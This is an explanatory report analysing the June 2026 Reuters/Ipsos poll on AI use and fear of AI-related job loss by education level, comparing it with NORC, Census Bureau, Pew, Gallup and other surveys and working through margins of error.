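# AI use and fear of job loss by education in the June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll

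## What did the poll ask, and what did it find?

In early June 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,531 US adults for the news agency Reuters. Most of the published questions were about politics, including Donald Trump's handling of the presidency, the war in Iran and the coming congressional elections. Four were about artificial intelligence (AI). In one, people were asked how far they considered themselves regular users of AI. The other three were about how much AI worried them, including the chance that they or someone they lived with would lose a job because of it.

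According to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 50% of college graduates said they regularly use AI, compared with 34% of people without a degree. But Reuters described the fear that AI could put someone in their household out of work, which 53% of adults shared, as spread "fairly evenly" by age, gender and education.

In this report, a graduate is an adult with at least a bachelor's degree, and a non-graduate is any other adult. The use gap is the 16-point difference between the two groups in regular AI use. Respondents have household job fear if they are very or somewhat concerned that AI will put them or someone in their household out of work.

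Ipsos conducted the poll from June 3 to June 8, amid what Reuters describes as a wave of AI-related job cuts at large companies. One of them, the software firm Intuit, had told staff in May that it would lay off 17% of its workforce. Reuters also notes that many of the cuts were at technology firms and that the US economy had been adding jobs strongly.

### How Ipsos found its respondents

The respondents came from KnowledgePanel, a standing group of about 60,000 people who have agreed to answer surveys online. People can join only by invitation, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel* page. Ipsos' *Panel Book* (2026) says the company picks addresses from the US Postal Service's file of delivery points, which covers every household in the country. According to Ipsos' recruitment slides (2021), each selected household gets a letter with a brochure, a reply form and two dollars in cash. Those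 that do not answer get a reminder letter and a postcard, and then a call if Ipsos has a telephone number for them.

Households without internet access get a free device and a connection. This matters more for a question about AI use than for most poll questions, because an online panel limited to people who already had a connection would miss the adults least able to use AI and overstate how many people use it.

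To draw a poll's sample, Ipsos first weights its whole panel, counting some people for a little more than one and others for a little less, until the panel resembles the population in such things as income, region and household size. Ipsos then selects members with a probability proportional to their weight, as Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Representativeness 2025* (2025) describes. Members of underrepresented groups have heavier weights and so a better chance of selection, which brings the sample close to balanced before the interviews begin. After the interviews, Ipsos weights again to correct for the people who did not respond.

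For the June poll, the second round of weighting used education, household income, age and gender, race, region, party and 2024 vote, among other things. Ipsos (2026) gives the details in the topline, a document that lists each question with the percentage for each answer. The weighting divides education into five levels, from less than high school to a master's degree or higher, with targets from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey. This keeps graduates from skewing the national totals if they answer surveys more readily than other people. The panel also has each member's education on file, in finer categories than the weighting uses, so Ipsos can split any answer by education without asking an extra question. Ipsos ran the survey only in English, so the results don't cover adults who could not have answered in English.

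### Margin of error and design effect

The margin of error measures how far a sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American professional body for pollsters, gives the example of a survey in which 58% approve of a governor, with a margin of 3 points, so the true figure is probably between 55% and 61%. Pollsters usually calculate the margin at the 95% level, meaning that if they drew a hundred samples, about 95 of the resulting ranges would include the true figure. A margin of error applies only when everyone had a known chance of selection, which is why the recruitment by post matters. For polls of volunteers, pollsters sometimes publish a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same but rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

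The margin of error for the whole June sample is 1.5 points, which Reuters rounded up to 2. It includes a design effect of 1.05, meaning that the survey's sampling and weighting made the variance of its results about 5% larger than in a simple random sample of the same size. Unequal weights increase the variance because some respondents count more than others. The effect here is small, and the 4,531 interviews give about the same precision as 4,315 from a simple random sample. Some surveys lose far more precision, and Langer Research Associates, a polling firm, warns that many published polls leave out the design effect and so understate their margins of error.

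The formula is short, and the comparison by education will need it. For a percentage *p*, written as a fraction, from *n* interviews:

margin = 1.96 × √(design effect × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This gives 0.0149, or 1.5 points, with *p* at 0.5 (where the margin is widest), *n* at 4,531 and a design effect of 1.05. Smaller groups have wider margins. The same calculation gives 2.7 points for the 1,338 Democrats in the sample, 2.6 for the 1,463 Republicans and 2.4 for the 1,730 others, matching the margins Ipsos prints.

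None of this covers other kinds of error, such as a badly worded question or a panel whose members differ from their neighbors in ways that the weights miss. AAPOR says nobody can measure a poll's total error. A 2023 study by Link and colleagues, cited in slides from Ipsos (2026), gives a rough guide for this panel. It found that KnowledgePanel results differed from outside benchmarks by 3.3 points on average, more than twice the sampling margin, so the true figure could be more than a point and a half away from 53%. Comparisons between groups are somewhat safer, because an error that shifts the figures for graduates and non-graduates equally doesn't change the gap between them. An error that differs by education would still distort it.

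### The question about use

Ipsos showed people a list of statements and asked how well each described their "own views or experiences". One was "I regularly use Artificial Intelligence (AI)". Of all adults, 6% said this described them extremely well, 9% very well, 25% somewhat well, 26% not too well and 32% not at all well, while 3% skipped the item. These figures add up to 101% because Ipsos rounds each one separately. The 40% that Reuters reports as using AI regularly is the sum of the first three answers.

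More than half of that 40% answered "somewhat well", the weakest of the three answers. That answer is hard to interpret when the question is about a habit. It could mean that a person uses AI every week but only for small things, or that they use it now and then and were not sure whether this counts as regular. A stricter measure that counted only the top two answers would put regular use at 15%.

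Ipsos also left both key terms undefined. "Regularly" could mean hourly or monthly. "Artificial Intelligence" could mean a chatbot that someone opens on purpose or the summary above their search results, and people who encounter AI inside other products may not think of themselves as using it. The question does not separate use at work from use at home. It measures whether people see themselves as regular AI users, which surely has a lot to do with how often they use it, but it does not count hours or sessions.

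Reuters gives the split by education only for the combined figure, so the extra 16 points of AI use among graduates could be people who use AI heavily, or mostly people who chose "somewhat well". Some of the gap might also come from graduates being readier to recognize what they use as AI. That is hard to rule out from one question, though the difference in labeling would have to be large to account for all 16 points.

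### The questions about worry

The other three questions all began, "How concerned are you, if at all, with the following?" One was about the possibility that AI "will put me or someone in my household out of work", another was about the possibility that it will eliminate jobs in some professions, and the third was about the increased use of AI. All adults got these questions, whether or not they had a job.

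| Answer | Someone in the household out of work | Jobs lost in some professions | Increased use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 27% | 41% | 38% |
| Somewhat concerned | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| Not very concerned | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| Not at all concerned | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| Not sure | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Skipped | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Concerned, combined** | **53%** | **75%** | **73%** |
| **Not concerned, combined** | **37%** | **17%** | **18%** |

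Household job fear is the 53% in the first column. The two answers that make it up, 27% and 25%, add to 52 rather than 53, again because of rounding. For example, 27.4% and 25.4% round to 27% and 25%, but their sum, 52.8%, rounds to 53%. The fear is split almost evenly between the strong answer and the mild one. Concern about jobs in general is more common and more intense, with 41% very concerned.

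Reuters wrongly reported that 37% of respondents did not worry "at all" about a job loss in the household. That figure combines the 22% who were not very concerned with the 15% who were not at all concerned. The other figures that Reuters quotes from the national results match the topline.

Reuters gives an earlier figure for only one of the three items. It compares the 73% who were concerned about the increased use of AI with 68% in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, and calls the new figure slightly higher. A 5-point rise between two samples of about this size and design would be more than chance, though a change in how Ipsos drew the sample could also move the figure by a few points. The question about job loss in the household was probably new, with no earlier figure to compare. Ipsos puts a year in its question codes, and the code for the household question has 26 where the one for increased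 use has 23.

### The missing figures by education

The Ipsos topline breaks down the AI answers only by party (Democrats, Republicans, and independents and others), so the 50% and 34% figures for regular use come from Reuters alone. Fear of job loss in the household was more common among Democrats (61%) than Republicans (47%). Reuters published the same party figures, but for education, age and gender it said only that the fear was spread "fairly evenly".

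There is no reason to doubt the reporter's description, "fairly evenly", since Reuters commissioned the poll with Ipsos and presumably had the full results. But the phrase doesn't show how large the difference between graduates and non-graduates was, or which group was more afraid. Arithmetic can narrow down some of this.

The first step is to find how large the two groups are. If *g* is the share of graduates, then the national figure for regular use must be the average of the two groups, each weighted by its size:

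50*g* + 34(1 − *g*) = 40

This gives 16*g* = 6, so *g* is 0.375. Graduates make up about 37.5% of the weighted sample, or roughly 1,700 of the 4,531 people, and non-graduates are the other 2,830 or so. Because all three percentages are rounded, the true share of graduates could be anywhere from about 31% to 44%. The numbers interviewed may differ a little from the weighted ones, but they should be close because the design effect is low. Since non-graduates outnumber graduates, they make up roughly half of all regular users, even though a non-graduate is much less likely to be one.

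With the sizes in hand, the formula gives a margin of about 2.4 points for graduates and 1.9 for non-graduates. A difference between two groups carries the chance error of both, and the two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2.4² + 1.9²) ≈ 3.1

A difference between graduates and non-graduates therefore has to exceed about 3 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. The uncertainty about the groups' sizes barely affects this threshold, which stays between 3.0 and 3.2 points if graduates make up anywhere from 31% to 44% of respondents.

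The 16-point gap in use is five times the threshold, too large for sampling chance to explain. Allowing for chance, the true gap is somewhere around 13 to 19 points. Graduates were far more likely to call themselves regular users, whatever people meant by that.

The phrase "fairly evenly" could also cover a gap of a few points in household job fear. The two groups have to average out to 53%. If graduates were 3 points more afraid, the figures would be about 55% for graduates and 52% for non-graduates. If non-graduates were 3 points more afraid, the figures would be about 54% for non-graduates and 51% for graduates. Most readers would call either pair even, and neither gap would be statistically significant by the same threshold. Reuters may also have used a looser standard, since it called a rise of 5 points since 2023 "slightly higher". A gap of 4 or 5 points would be statistically significant,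 but a reporter might still have described it as fairly even.

If Reuters described its data fairly, the two groups differed by about 16 points in regular AI use but probably by no more than a few points in fear of job loss, and either group could be the more fearful one. Even a gap in fear of exactly zero in the sample would not prove that the groups are equally afraid, because the true difference could still be up to 3 points in either direction.

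## Why do college graduates use AI more?

Most other surveys find a wider gap in AI use between graduates and non-graduates than the 16 points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the pollster counts as use. On one measure, daily use at home, there was almost no gap.

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked adults three times in 2025 how often they used AI in everyday life and at work. According to its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 78% of college graduates used AI at least occasionally in everyday life in November, compared with 50% of people with no education beyond high school, and the gap was wider at work.

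The Census Bureau asked in June 2025 whether anyone in the household had used an AI tool in the past two months. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, analyzed 7,209 of the answers and found that use rose with each level of education, from 42% of people with no college to 71% of those with a bachelor's degree and 80% of those with a graduate degree. In March 2026 the Bureau asked workers about 11 tasks they might have used AI for at work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) breaks down the results by education for one of these tasks: interpreting, translating or summarizing information.

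| What counts as use | Source | Graduates | Some college | High school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use in everyday life, November 2025 | NORC | 78% | 60% | 50% |
| Any use at work, November 2025 | NORC | 74% | 48% | 38% |
| Someone in the household used AI in the past two months, June 2025 | Ford and Ford | 75% | 55% | 42% |
| Worker has used AI to interpret, translate or summarize, March 2026 | U.S. Census Bureau | 46% | 25% | 16% |
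| Used AI at work in the last week, among people who use it at work, March 2026 | U.S. Census Bureau | 75% | 62% | 59% |

Reuters compared graduates with all non-graduates, which gives a smaller gap than comparing the most educated group with the least educated. Merging the two lower groups in the household data, weighted by size, gives 48% for non-graduates and 75% for graduates, a gap of 27 points. The same merger gives gaps of about 24 points for NORC's question on everyday life and 32 for its question on work. All three gaps are still well above 16 points.

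The likely reason is that "regularly" implies more frequent use than "at least occasionally", and many of the additional graduates who use AI do so only occasionally. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) found that in August 2025, about the same share of people at every level of education used AI daily in their personal lives, but graduates were more likely to use it occasionally and less likely to avoid it altogether. At work, they were also more likely to use it weekly.

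Question wording affects the measured level of AI use even more than the gap between education groups. Brookings, a think tank, surveyed members of the same panel as NORC in June 2025. The EDU Ledger reported that 33% of graduates in the Brookings survey said they currently used AI tools professionally, compared with 20% of people with some college and 12% of those with a high school education. Two months earlier, NORC had asked about any use at the workplace and found 58%, 36% and 27%.

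### Is the gap closing?

NORC's three surveys show no sign that the gap in AI use between college graduates and people with a high school education or less is narrowing. The gap in everyday use was 20 points in April 2025, 17 in August and 28 in November. The gap in use at work was 31, 20 and 36 points. But each survey had only about 1,100 to 1,250 respondents, and chance alone could change a gap by around 9 points from one survey to another. The gap may have widened over the year, but the samples are too small to be sure. It will probably narrow at some point, if only because 78% of graduates already use AI, which doesn't leave much room for that share to rise.

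Some larger or newer surveys are less helpful on education. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults in a February Pew Research Center survey used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. It breaks down chatbot use by age and income but not by education. The research group Epoch AI, which polls with Ipsos, began a monthly series in October 2026, but its *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that changes in the questions may affect comparisons with the group's polls from March and July.

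### The work itself

The simplest explanation is that graduates' jobs involve more of the writing, analysis and coding that AI can help with. The best evidence comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a quarterly survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. Workers see the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from a federal database. They report which of these they perform, and then which ones generative AI (the kind that produces text, images, audio or video) regularly helps with.

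In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but the rate varied widely by occupation. Bick and colleagues pooled four surveys and found that 79% of software developers and 80% of personal financial advisors used it, compared with 15% of stockers and order fillers, 14% of janitors and 11% of fast food workers. Use also varied by task. Among people whose job includes preparing research reports, 61% used AI for it, while nobody in the survey used it for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients. Gallup's quarterly survey of the US workforce also found AI use highest in technology, finance and higher education, and lower in retail, manufacturing and healthcare.

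Workers' use of AI depends on both what it can do for their job and how free they are to use it. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with the use they would expect from an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI can do or speed up. They expected 54% of receptionists and 61% of medical secretaries to use AI, but only 8% and 17% did. Among chief executives, 80% used it, compared with an expected 52%. They suggest that privacy rules and standardized procedures hold back clerical workers, while people with more autonomy can experiment. That would tend to widen the gap between graduates and other workers, since many clerical jobs don't require a degree. But the pattern doesn't always follow education. Among construction equipment operators, 61% used AI, compared with an expected 20%.

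The gap between college graduates and others is also large for AI use at home, which differences in their jobs don't seem to explain directly. Bick and colleagues suggest that people who learn to use AI at work may carry the habit home.

To test this, they had to separate the job's influence from workers' own enthusiasm for AI, which could lead them to use it everywhere. They measured how much each worker's job encourages AI use by calculating how often other people use AI for the same tasks. They estimated that using AI at work raised the chance of using it outside work by about 50 percentage points, give or take 25. If that is right, a 30-point gap in use at work would produce a gap of about 15 points outside work among people with jobs.

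The method assumes that, within a broad occupational group, people who are keen on AI are no more likely than others to hold the jobs with the most AI-friendly tasks. This is a fairly strong assumption, because a marketing manager who likes new software may well have chosen a role with more data analysis.

### Employers who supply AI

Some people use AI because their employer bought it, trained them on it or told them to use it. *Mind the Gap*, a study of workers and firms in the US and Europe by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, found that AI adoption is closely linked to whether firms actively encourage it. Epoch AI found that workers whose employer pays for their subscription use AI for work far more than those on free plans, with people who pay for their own in between. In a survey of 100,000 Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Ford and Ford, employers' restrictions and the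 need for training were the main barriers for people who did not use ChatGPT.

None of these findings compares graduates with non-graduates. The link to education is an inference from the fact that the industries that use AI most, such as technology and finance, also employ a lot of graduates. It's also unclear whether company subscriptions lead staff to use AI, since a company may buy them because its staff already use it.

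Employers' spending can't explain all use of AI at work. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) found that 50% of people who used AI for work relied on a free plan or paid for it themselves, while 33% had access paid for by their employer and 11% had both their employer's and their own. In Gallup's survey from late 2025, 41% of employees said their organization had not implemented AI tools, and another 21% did not know whether it had.

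### Income and age

AI use rises with income about as steeply as with education. In Pew's survey, 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among workers in December 2024. About 20% of those earning under $50,000 used generative AI for their jobs, compared with nearly 50% of those earning over $200,000. Nearly 50% of workers with graduate degrees used it for their jobs, as did 37% of other college graduates and about 20% of workers without a degree.

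The price of a subscription is probably only a small part of why college graduates use AI more, since the leading chatbots have free plans that are easy to use regularly. Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Six in ten called a lack of interest a major reason, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. Cost was not one of the five, so we can't rule it out from this survey, but a cheaper subscription is unlikely to persuade people who aren't interested in a free product.

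Ford and Ford found that income helps predict whether a household uses AI but has little to do with how many purposes its users have for it. That number again depends on education and age. If subscriptions explained why graduates use AI more, I would expect income to matter more among users, because a paid plan should matter most to people who already use AI a lot. I suspect income predicts AI use mostly because it reflects the kind of job a person has.

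AI use varies a lot with age, but age probably explains only a small part of the gap between graduates and non-graduates. Pew found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. For age to produce a large gap, the two groups would have to differ a lot in age. If non-graduates were 5 points more likely to be 65 or over, and graduates 5 points more likely to be 30 to 49, the 38-point difference in use between those ages would produce a gap of about 2 points (5% of 38). Many of the youngest adults, who use AI the most, have also not had time to finish a degree, which narrows the gap.

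### How much is the job and how much is the schooling?

The ideal comparison would be between the AI use of graduates and non-graduates who do the same work for the same pay. Ford and Ford partly made this comparison with a regression, which estimates how much two groups would differ if they were alike in the other characteristics it includes. Before any adjustment, people with a bachelor's degree were 28.7 points more likely than those with no college to live in a household that used AI. The difference was 14.7 points after Ford and Ford adjusted for age, income, sex, race, remote work and living in a metropolitan area.

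About half of the gap is therefore associated with those other characteristics. The remaining half is not purely an effect of schooling, because the regression does not include occupation. An accountant and a store manager may have the same age and income but very different uses for AI. Remote work partly captures this difference, because people who can work from home mostly work at computers. The answers also cover the whole household, so a graduate may be reporting a spouse's or a teenager's use.

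Bick and colleagues compare people in the same occupation and people who perform the same task. They report how much of the variation in AI use each factor accounts for, where 100% would mean that it predicts perfectly who uses AI. Occupation accounts for just under 18% of the variation in who uses AI at work. The task accounts for 11.2% of the variation in who uses AI on a particular task. Adding education, race, sex and age raises this to 12.7%. Adding the worker's identity, which accounts for some people using AI more than others across all their tasks, raises it to 44%.

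The step from 11.2% to 12.7% looks like proof that education hardly matters once people do the same work. It isn't, because a sizable gap between two groups can account for very little of the variation between individuals. The use gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is a good example. With graduates at 37.5% of the sample and regular use at 40% overall, the share of variation that the 16-point gap accounts for is

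0.16² × 0.375 × 0.625 ÷ (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.025

or 2.5%. A rise of 1.5 points from adding demographics therefore leaves room for a gap of several points between graduates and non-graduates doing the same task.

The comparison does show that people with the same education and the same tasks differ a great deal in whether they use AI. Bick and colleagues think experience is one reason. Among workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users. The average job had 4.7 tasks. The difference could also arise because people who started earlier were keener to begin with.

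My best guess is that the job, including its pay and employer, accounts for more than half of the gap in AI use. Ford and Ford's adjustments remove about half of the gap without including occupation, and adjusting for occupation would probably remove more. The rest could reflect something people learn in college, such as comfort with long texts, or something about who goes to college. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in 2024 that personal computers had spread in a very similar way by education and occupation in their early years.

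### What "regularly" means in an office and a warehouse

The poll didn't define "regularly," so people probably judged it partly by comparing themselves with those around them. A warehouse worker who asks a chatbot for help with a form or a recipe twice a week may feel like a regular user, because few stockers and order fillers use AI on the job. A software developer with the same habit, whose colleagues have AI running all day, might feel that they barely use it. If many people answered this way, the poll understates how much more often graduates use AI than non-graduates.

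Differences in what people recognize as AI would make the gap look larger than it is. An office worker sees AI labeled in email, meeting notes and documents, while a warehouse worker may spend the whole shift following instructions from software that plans routes with AI and not count that as using AI. Bick and colleagues warn that their survey captures only the use that people are aware of.

People count different things as AI. In Pew's results, about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, yet 36% say they interact with AI at least several times a day, so many of them must be counting something other than chatbots. Results also vary with the wording of the question. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* page, from August 2026, reports that 24% of Americans say they use AI tools "often", well below the 40% who called themselves regular users in June.

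I don't know which bias is larger. Asking people how many days they used AI in the past week, with examples of what to count, would avoid much of the problem. The Census Bureau's question about last week comes closer to this. Graduates lead on it too, by 75% to 62% and 59%, even though it covers only people who already use AI at work.

### Skill, benefit and dependence

People who use AI regularly don't necessarily use it well. Ford and Ford describe a study by Bassignana and colleagues, who surveyed 1,000 adults in the US and UK and collected 6,482 of their real requests to chatbots. People of higher socioeconomic status used chatbots more for writing, coding and data analysis, while those of lower status used them more for entertainment and general knowledge. Ford and Ford conclude that people of lower status get less productive value out of AI. They may be right, but what people ask for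 doesn't measure how well they ask or what they gain from the answer.

The group that uses AI less could even gain more from each use. Ford and Ford also cite an experiment by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and the less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The experiment covered one job with a tool built for it, so it is weak evidence of what a cook or a nurse would gain from a chatbot. But it is a reason not to treat the 16-point gap in use as a gap in benefit.

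Workers' estimates of how much time AI saves them vary widely. The Census Bureau found that, among those who had used AI at work in the past week, 31% thought it had saved them one to two hours and 15% thought it had saved them more than four. Another 10% said it had saved them no time, and 3% said they had lost time by using it.

How often people use AI is also a poor guide to how much they depend on it. Hartley and colleagues found that the median worker who uses generative AI on the job spends five hours a week with it. Some of these workers could easily go back to writing their own emails. Someone who uses a chatbot once a month to write a letter in a language they barely know might find it much harder to do without.

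## Do other surveys find the same fear at every level of education?

Like the Reuters/Ipsos poll, other surveys from 2026 mostly find that graduates and non-graduates differ little in their fear of what AI will do to jobs. As recently as 2021, though, workers without a degree were much more likely than graduates to worry that technology would make their jobs obsolete. Graduates remain far more likely to expect AI to improve their own work, and people who never went to college may still be the most afraid.

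These surveys test the pattern only indirectly because none of them used the household question from the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Their questions were about the economy, workers in general or the respondent's own job.

### The economy and one's own job

The closest match is a survey that Ipsos ran for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group. It began three days after the Reuters poll ended and used the same panel. The respondents were 1,533 people aged 18 to 75, of whom 1,309 had a job and the rest wanted one. Ipsos ran the survey in Spanish as well as English, so it reached some workers whom the Reuters poll missed.

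Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) asked respondents to choose between two statements about AI in US workplaces. The statement that AI would make the worker experience worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers" was chosen by 67%, while 30% chose the statement that it would improve the experience by saving time on repetitive tasks and helping with harder ones. According to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), the negative view was consistent across race, gender, education and income.

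That supports Reuters' "fairly evenly", though "consistent" is about as vague. If graduates made up 40% of the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points between them and everyone else, so Ipsos could reasonably have called a gap of that size consistent. Both surveys also draw on the same panel, so if its non-graduates are unusually relaxed or anxious about AI, both will have the same error.

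The answers are harder to interpret because the pessimistic statement combines job losses with pressure to produce more, and the question offered no middle option. An accountant who expects to keep their job but handle twice as many clients would choose the same answer as a warehouse worker who expects a robot to replace them. Graduates and non-graduates could therefore give the pessimistic answer equally often for different reasons.

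Ipsos also asked the 1,309 people with jobs how AI would affect their own job. Only 6% said AI would replace it, while 34% said AI would improve it by helping with some tasks, 24% said AI would make it harder or less satisfying, and 34% expected no effect. Nearly half of workers with a degree expected AI to improve their job by helping them, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less.

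This large gap in hope doesn't necessarily mean there is a gap in fear. A cook who doesn't expect AI to improve the job may think AI is irrelevant to cooking. Workers with a high school education or less use AI at work much less than graduates do, so many of them probably chose "no effect".

So few workers expect AI to replace them that the gap between graduates and non-graduates can't be very large. If graduates are 40% of workers, the gap would be 10 points if only non-graduates gave that answer and 15 points if only graduates did. The real gap is surely smaller than either.

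If about two-thirds of graduates chose the pessimistic statement about the economy, and nearly half expected AI to improve their own job, then at least one in ten must expect AI to be good for them and bad for workers in general. Those views are consistent. Ipsos found that 51% of respondents thought the benefits of AI at work would go only or mostly to business owners and executives, while 6% thought they would go only or mostly to workers.

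### More worry among voters with less education

A poll from the same week points to a modest difference by education. Noble Predictive Insights, a polling company, surveyed 2,585 registered voters from June 1 to June 4 for The Center Square, a news service. According to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 36% were very concerned about AI replacing them at work and 34% were somewhat concerned. About 40% of people with a high school education or less were very concerned, as were 38% of people with no college degree and 41% of those with household incomes under $50,000.

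The Center Square gives no figure for graduates, but the other figures imply one. If the 38% covers all non-graduates, and graduates made up 40% of the sample, then the share of graduates who were very concerned, *x*, follows from

0.6 × 38 + 0.4*x* = 36

which gives 33%, or 5 points less than non-graduates. Rounding in the published figures means the gap could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 7.5 points. "No college degree" might also mean only people who started college and didn't finish. In that case, the share of graduates would be nearer 32%, and the gap would be 7 or 8 points.

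Chance could produce a gap of about 4 points in a sample this size, and somewhat more after weighting. The difference is therefore probably real, but it is much smaller than the 16-point gap in AI use and looks smaller than the 10-point gap between Democrats (41%) and Republicans (31%) in the same poll.

Both this result and Reuters' description could be true. The Center Square's figures by education are for the strongest answer only, while Reuters combined "very concerned" with "somewhat concerned". The combined totals could be almost equal even if non-graduates were more likely to answer "very concerned" and graduates "somewhat concerned".

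It's also unclear whose jobs the voters had in mind. The Center Square mostly describes the question as being about respondents' own jobs, but for the oldest group it also mentions the jobs of "others in the community". Among people aged 65 and over, 72% were concerned, compared with 66% of those under 30. Most people over 65 have retired, so many of them were probably thinking of other people's jobs. The overall figure of 70% is also closer to the 75% in the Reuters poll who were concerned about AI eliminating jobs in some professions than to the 53% who worried about their own household.

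Mike Noble, founder of the polling company, told The Center Square that people with less education are less "plugged in" and therefore more concerned. The figures show only a correlation between less education and more concern, and low income could explain at least part of it.

### Gallup's question since 2017

Gallup has asked about technology and jobs since 2017, so we can see how the education groups have changed. Its question measures own-job fear, meaning a worker's concern that they will lose their own job to AI or other technology. Gallup (2023) asks employed adults whether they are worried about several things happening to them "personally, in the near future", including their job becoming obsolete because of technology. The question doesn't mention AI, and people can answer only that they are worried or not worried.

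*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers in August 2026 worried that technology would make their job obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier. In 2017 it was 13%. Fewer workers in the 2026 survey (24%) worried about being laid off, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In 2017, more workers worried about a layoff (19%) than about their job becoming obsolete.

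The 27% is much higher than the 6% who told Ipsos two months earlier that AI would replace their job. The main reason is probably that Ipsos asked what people thought would happen, while Gallup asked what worried them. People often worry about things they think are unlikely.

The available 2026 figures by education come from Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), an agency report carried by a Malaysian news channel. It says 29% of graduates and 25% of non-graduates were worried, up from 15% and 10% in 2017.

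The 2017 figures for graduates and non-graduates are almost certainly swapped. Marketplace (2023) reported that workers without degrees had been the most anxious for as long as Gallup had asked the question. Gallup's published total for 2017, 13%, also suggests a swap. Graduates made up 40% of the workers in Gallup's weighted 2023 sample. With that share, 10% of graduates and 15% of non-graduates average out to 13%, while the reverse gives 12%.

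If the report also swapped the groups for 2026, non-graduates are still slightly more worried, at 29% to 25%. The total doesn't show whether it did, because it rounds to 27% either way. In both cases, the groups are 4 points apart and both are more worried than in 2017.

| Year | All workers | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% | 10% (probably) | 15% (probably) |
| 2019 | 17% | 11% | 21% |
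| 2021 | 15% | 8% | Low 20s |
| 2023 | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| 2026 | 27% | 25% or 29% | 29% or 25% |

Gallup's samples are too small to show that graduates and non-graduates are equally worried. Its August survey included about 500 workers (Gallup, 2026), so a gap between the two groups would have to exceed about 9 points to be statistically significant, compared with about 3 in the Reuters poll. The samples are large enough to show that the wide gap of 2019 and 2021 has shrunk.

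### How graduates caught up

Most of the change came between 2021 and 2023. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that worry rose from 8% to 20% among college graduates but stayed almost unchanged, at 24%, among non-graduates.

The rise from 8% to 20% could be partly due to chance because the group is small. Gallup interviewed 239 graduates with jobs in 2023. Its margin of error of 5 points for all 491 workers implies a design effect of about 1.3, which puts the margin for graduates at about 6 points. If the 2021 survey had a similar number of graduates, a rise of more than about 7 points would be statistically significant. The reported rise of 12 points is well above that, though the true rise could be anywhere from about 5 to 19 points.

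OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys. Gallup suggests that it changed people's idea of which jobs computers could do. Robots had seemed to threaten warehouse and factory jobs, but now writing and coding, which are more often graduates' work, seemed at risk too. The survey had no question about why people were worried, and other things could have changed their minds in those two years.

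The best evidence for the ChatGPT explanation is that other fears about work hardly changed. Between 2021 and 2023, worry about being laid off went from 18% to 20%, about lower wages from 23% to 24% and about shorter hours from 20% to 19%. Gallup tracks six such worries and says only the one about technology rose by a statistically significant amount. If graduates had just become more nervous about the economy, fear of layoffs should have risen noticeably too.

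Worry about technology also became unusually even between graduates and non-graduates. In 2019, Gallup found that non-graduates were about 10 points more likely than graduates to worry about technology (21% to 11%) and about being laid off (19% to 9%). By 2023, the gap over technology had fallen to 4 points. If the two groups without a degree in Gallup's 2023 figures are merged, the gap over layoffs was still about 9 points (23% to 14%). The gap over shorter hours was 15 points (25% to 10%), almost the same as in 2019. The gap over wages narrowed to 6 points.

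The further rise since 2023 is harder to explain. If graduates are now at 25% and non-graduates at 29%, both groups have risen by 5 points. If the figures are the other way round, graduates have risen by 9 points and non-graduates by only 1.

Graduates have also become unusually pessimistic about finding work, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. Telemundo Nebraska's *Workers' job market gloom has increased dramatically over the past few years* reports a Gallup survey in which 19% of workers with a degree thought it was a good time to find a quality job, compared with 35% of workers without one. It links graduates' growing pessimism to two years of weak hiring in many white-collar fields. Axios' *College-educated workers think the job market is as bad as it was* (2026) quotes a Gallup researcher who found that more educated workers were "markedly less optimistic" in 2025.

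In 2023, by contrast, Americans were still mostly positive about the job market. A graduate who doesn't expect to find another job has more reason to worry about losing the current one, whatever the threat. Some of the similarity in fear between the education groups in 2026 may therefore come from weak hiring rather than a shared view of AI.

### Differences among non-graduates

Grouping all non-graduates together may hide the most worried people. In Gallup's 2023 survey, 32% of workers with a high school education or less feared that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with 16% of those with some college and 20% of graduates. The average of the two lower groups is 24%, close to the graduates' 20%, although each group is 8 points away from that average.

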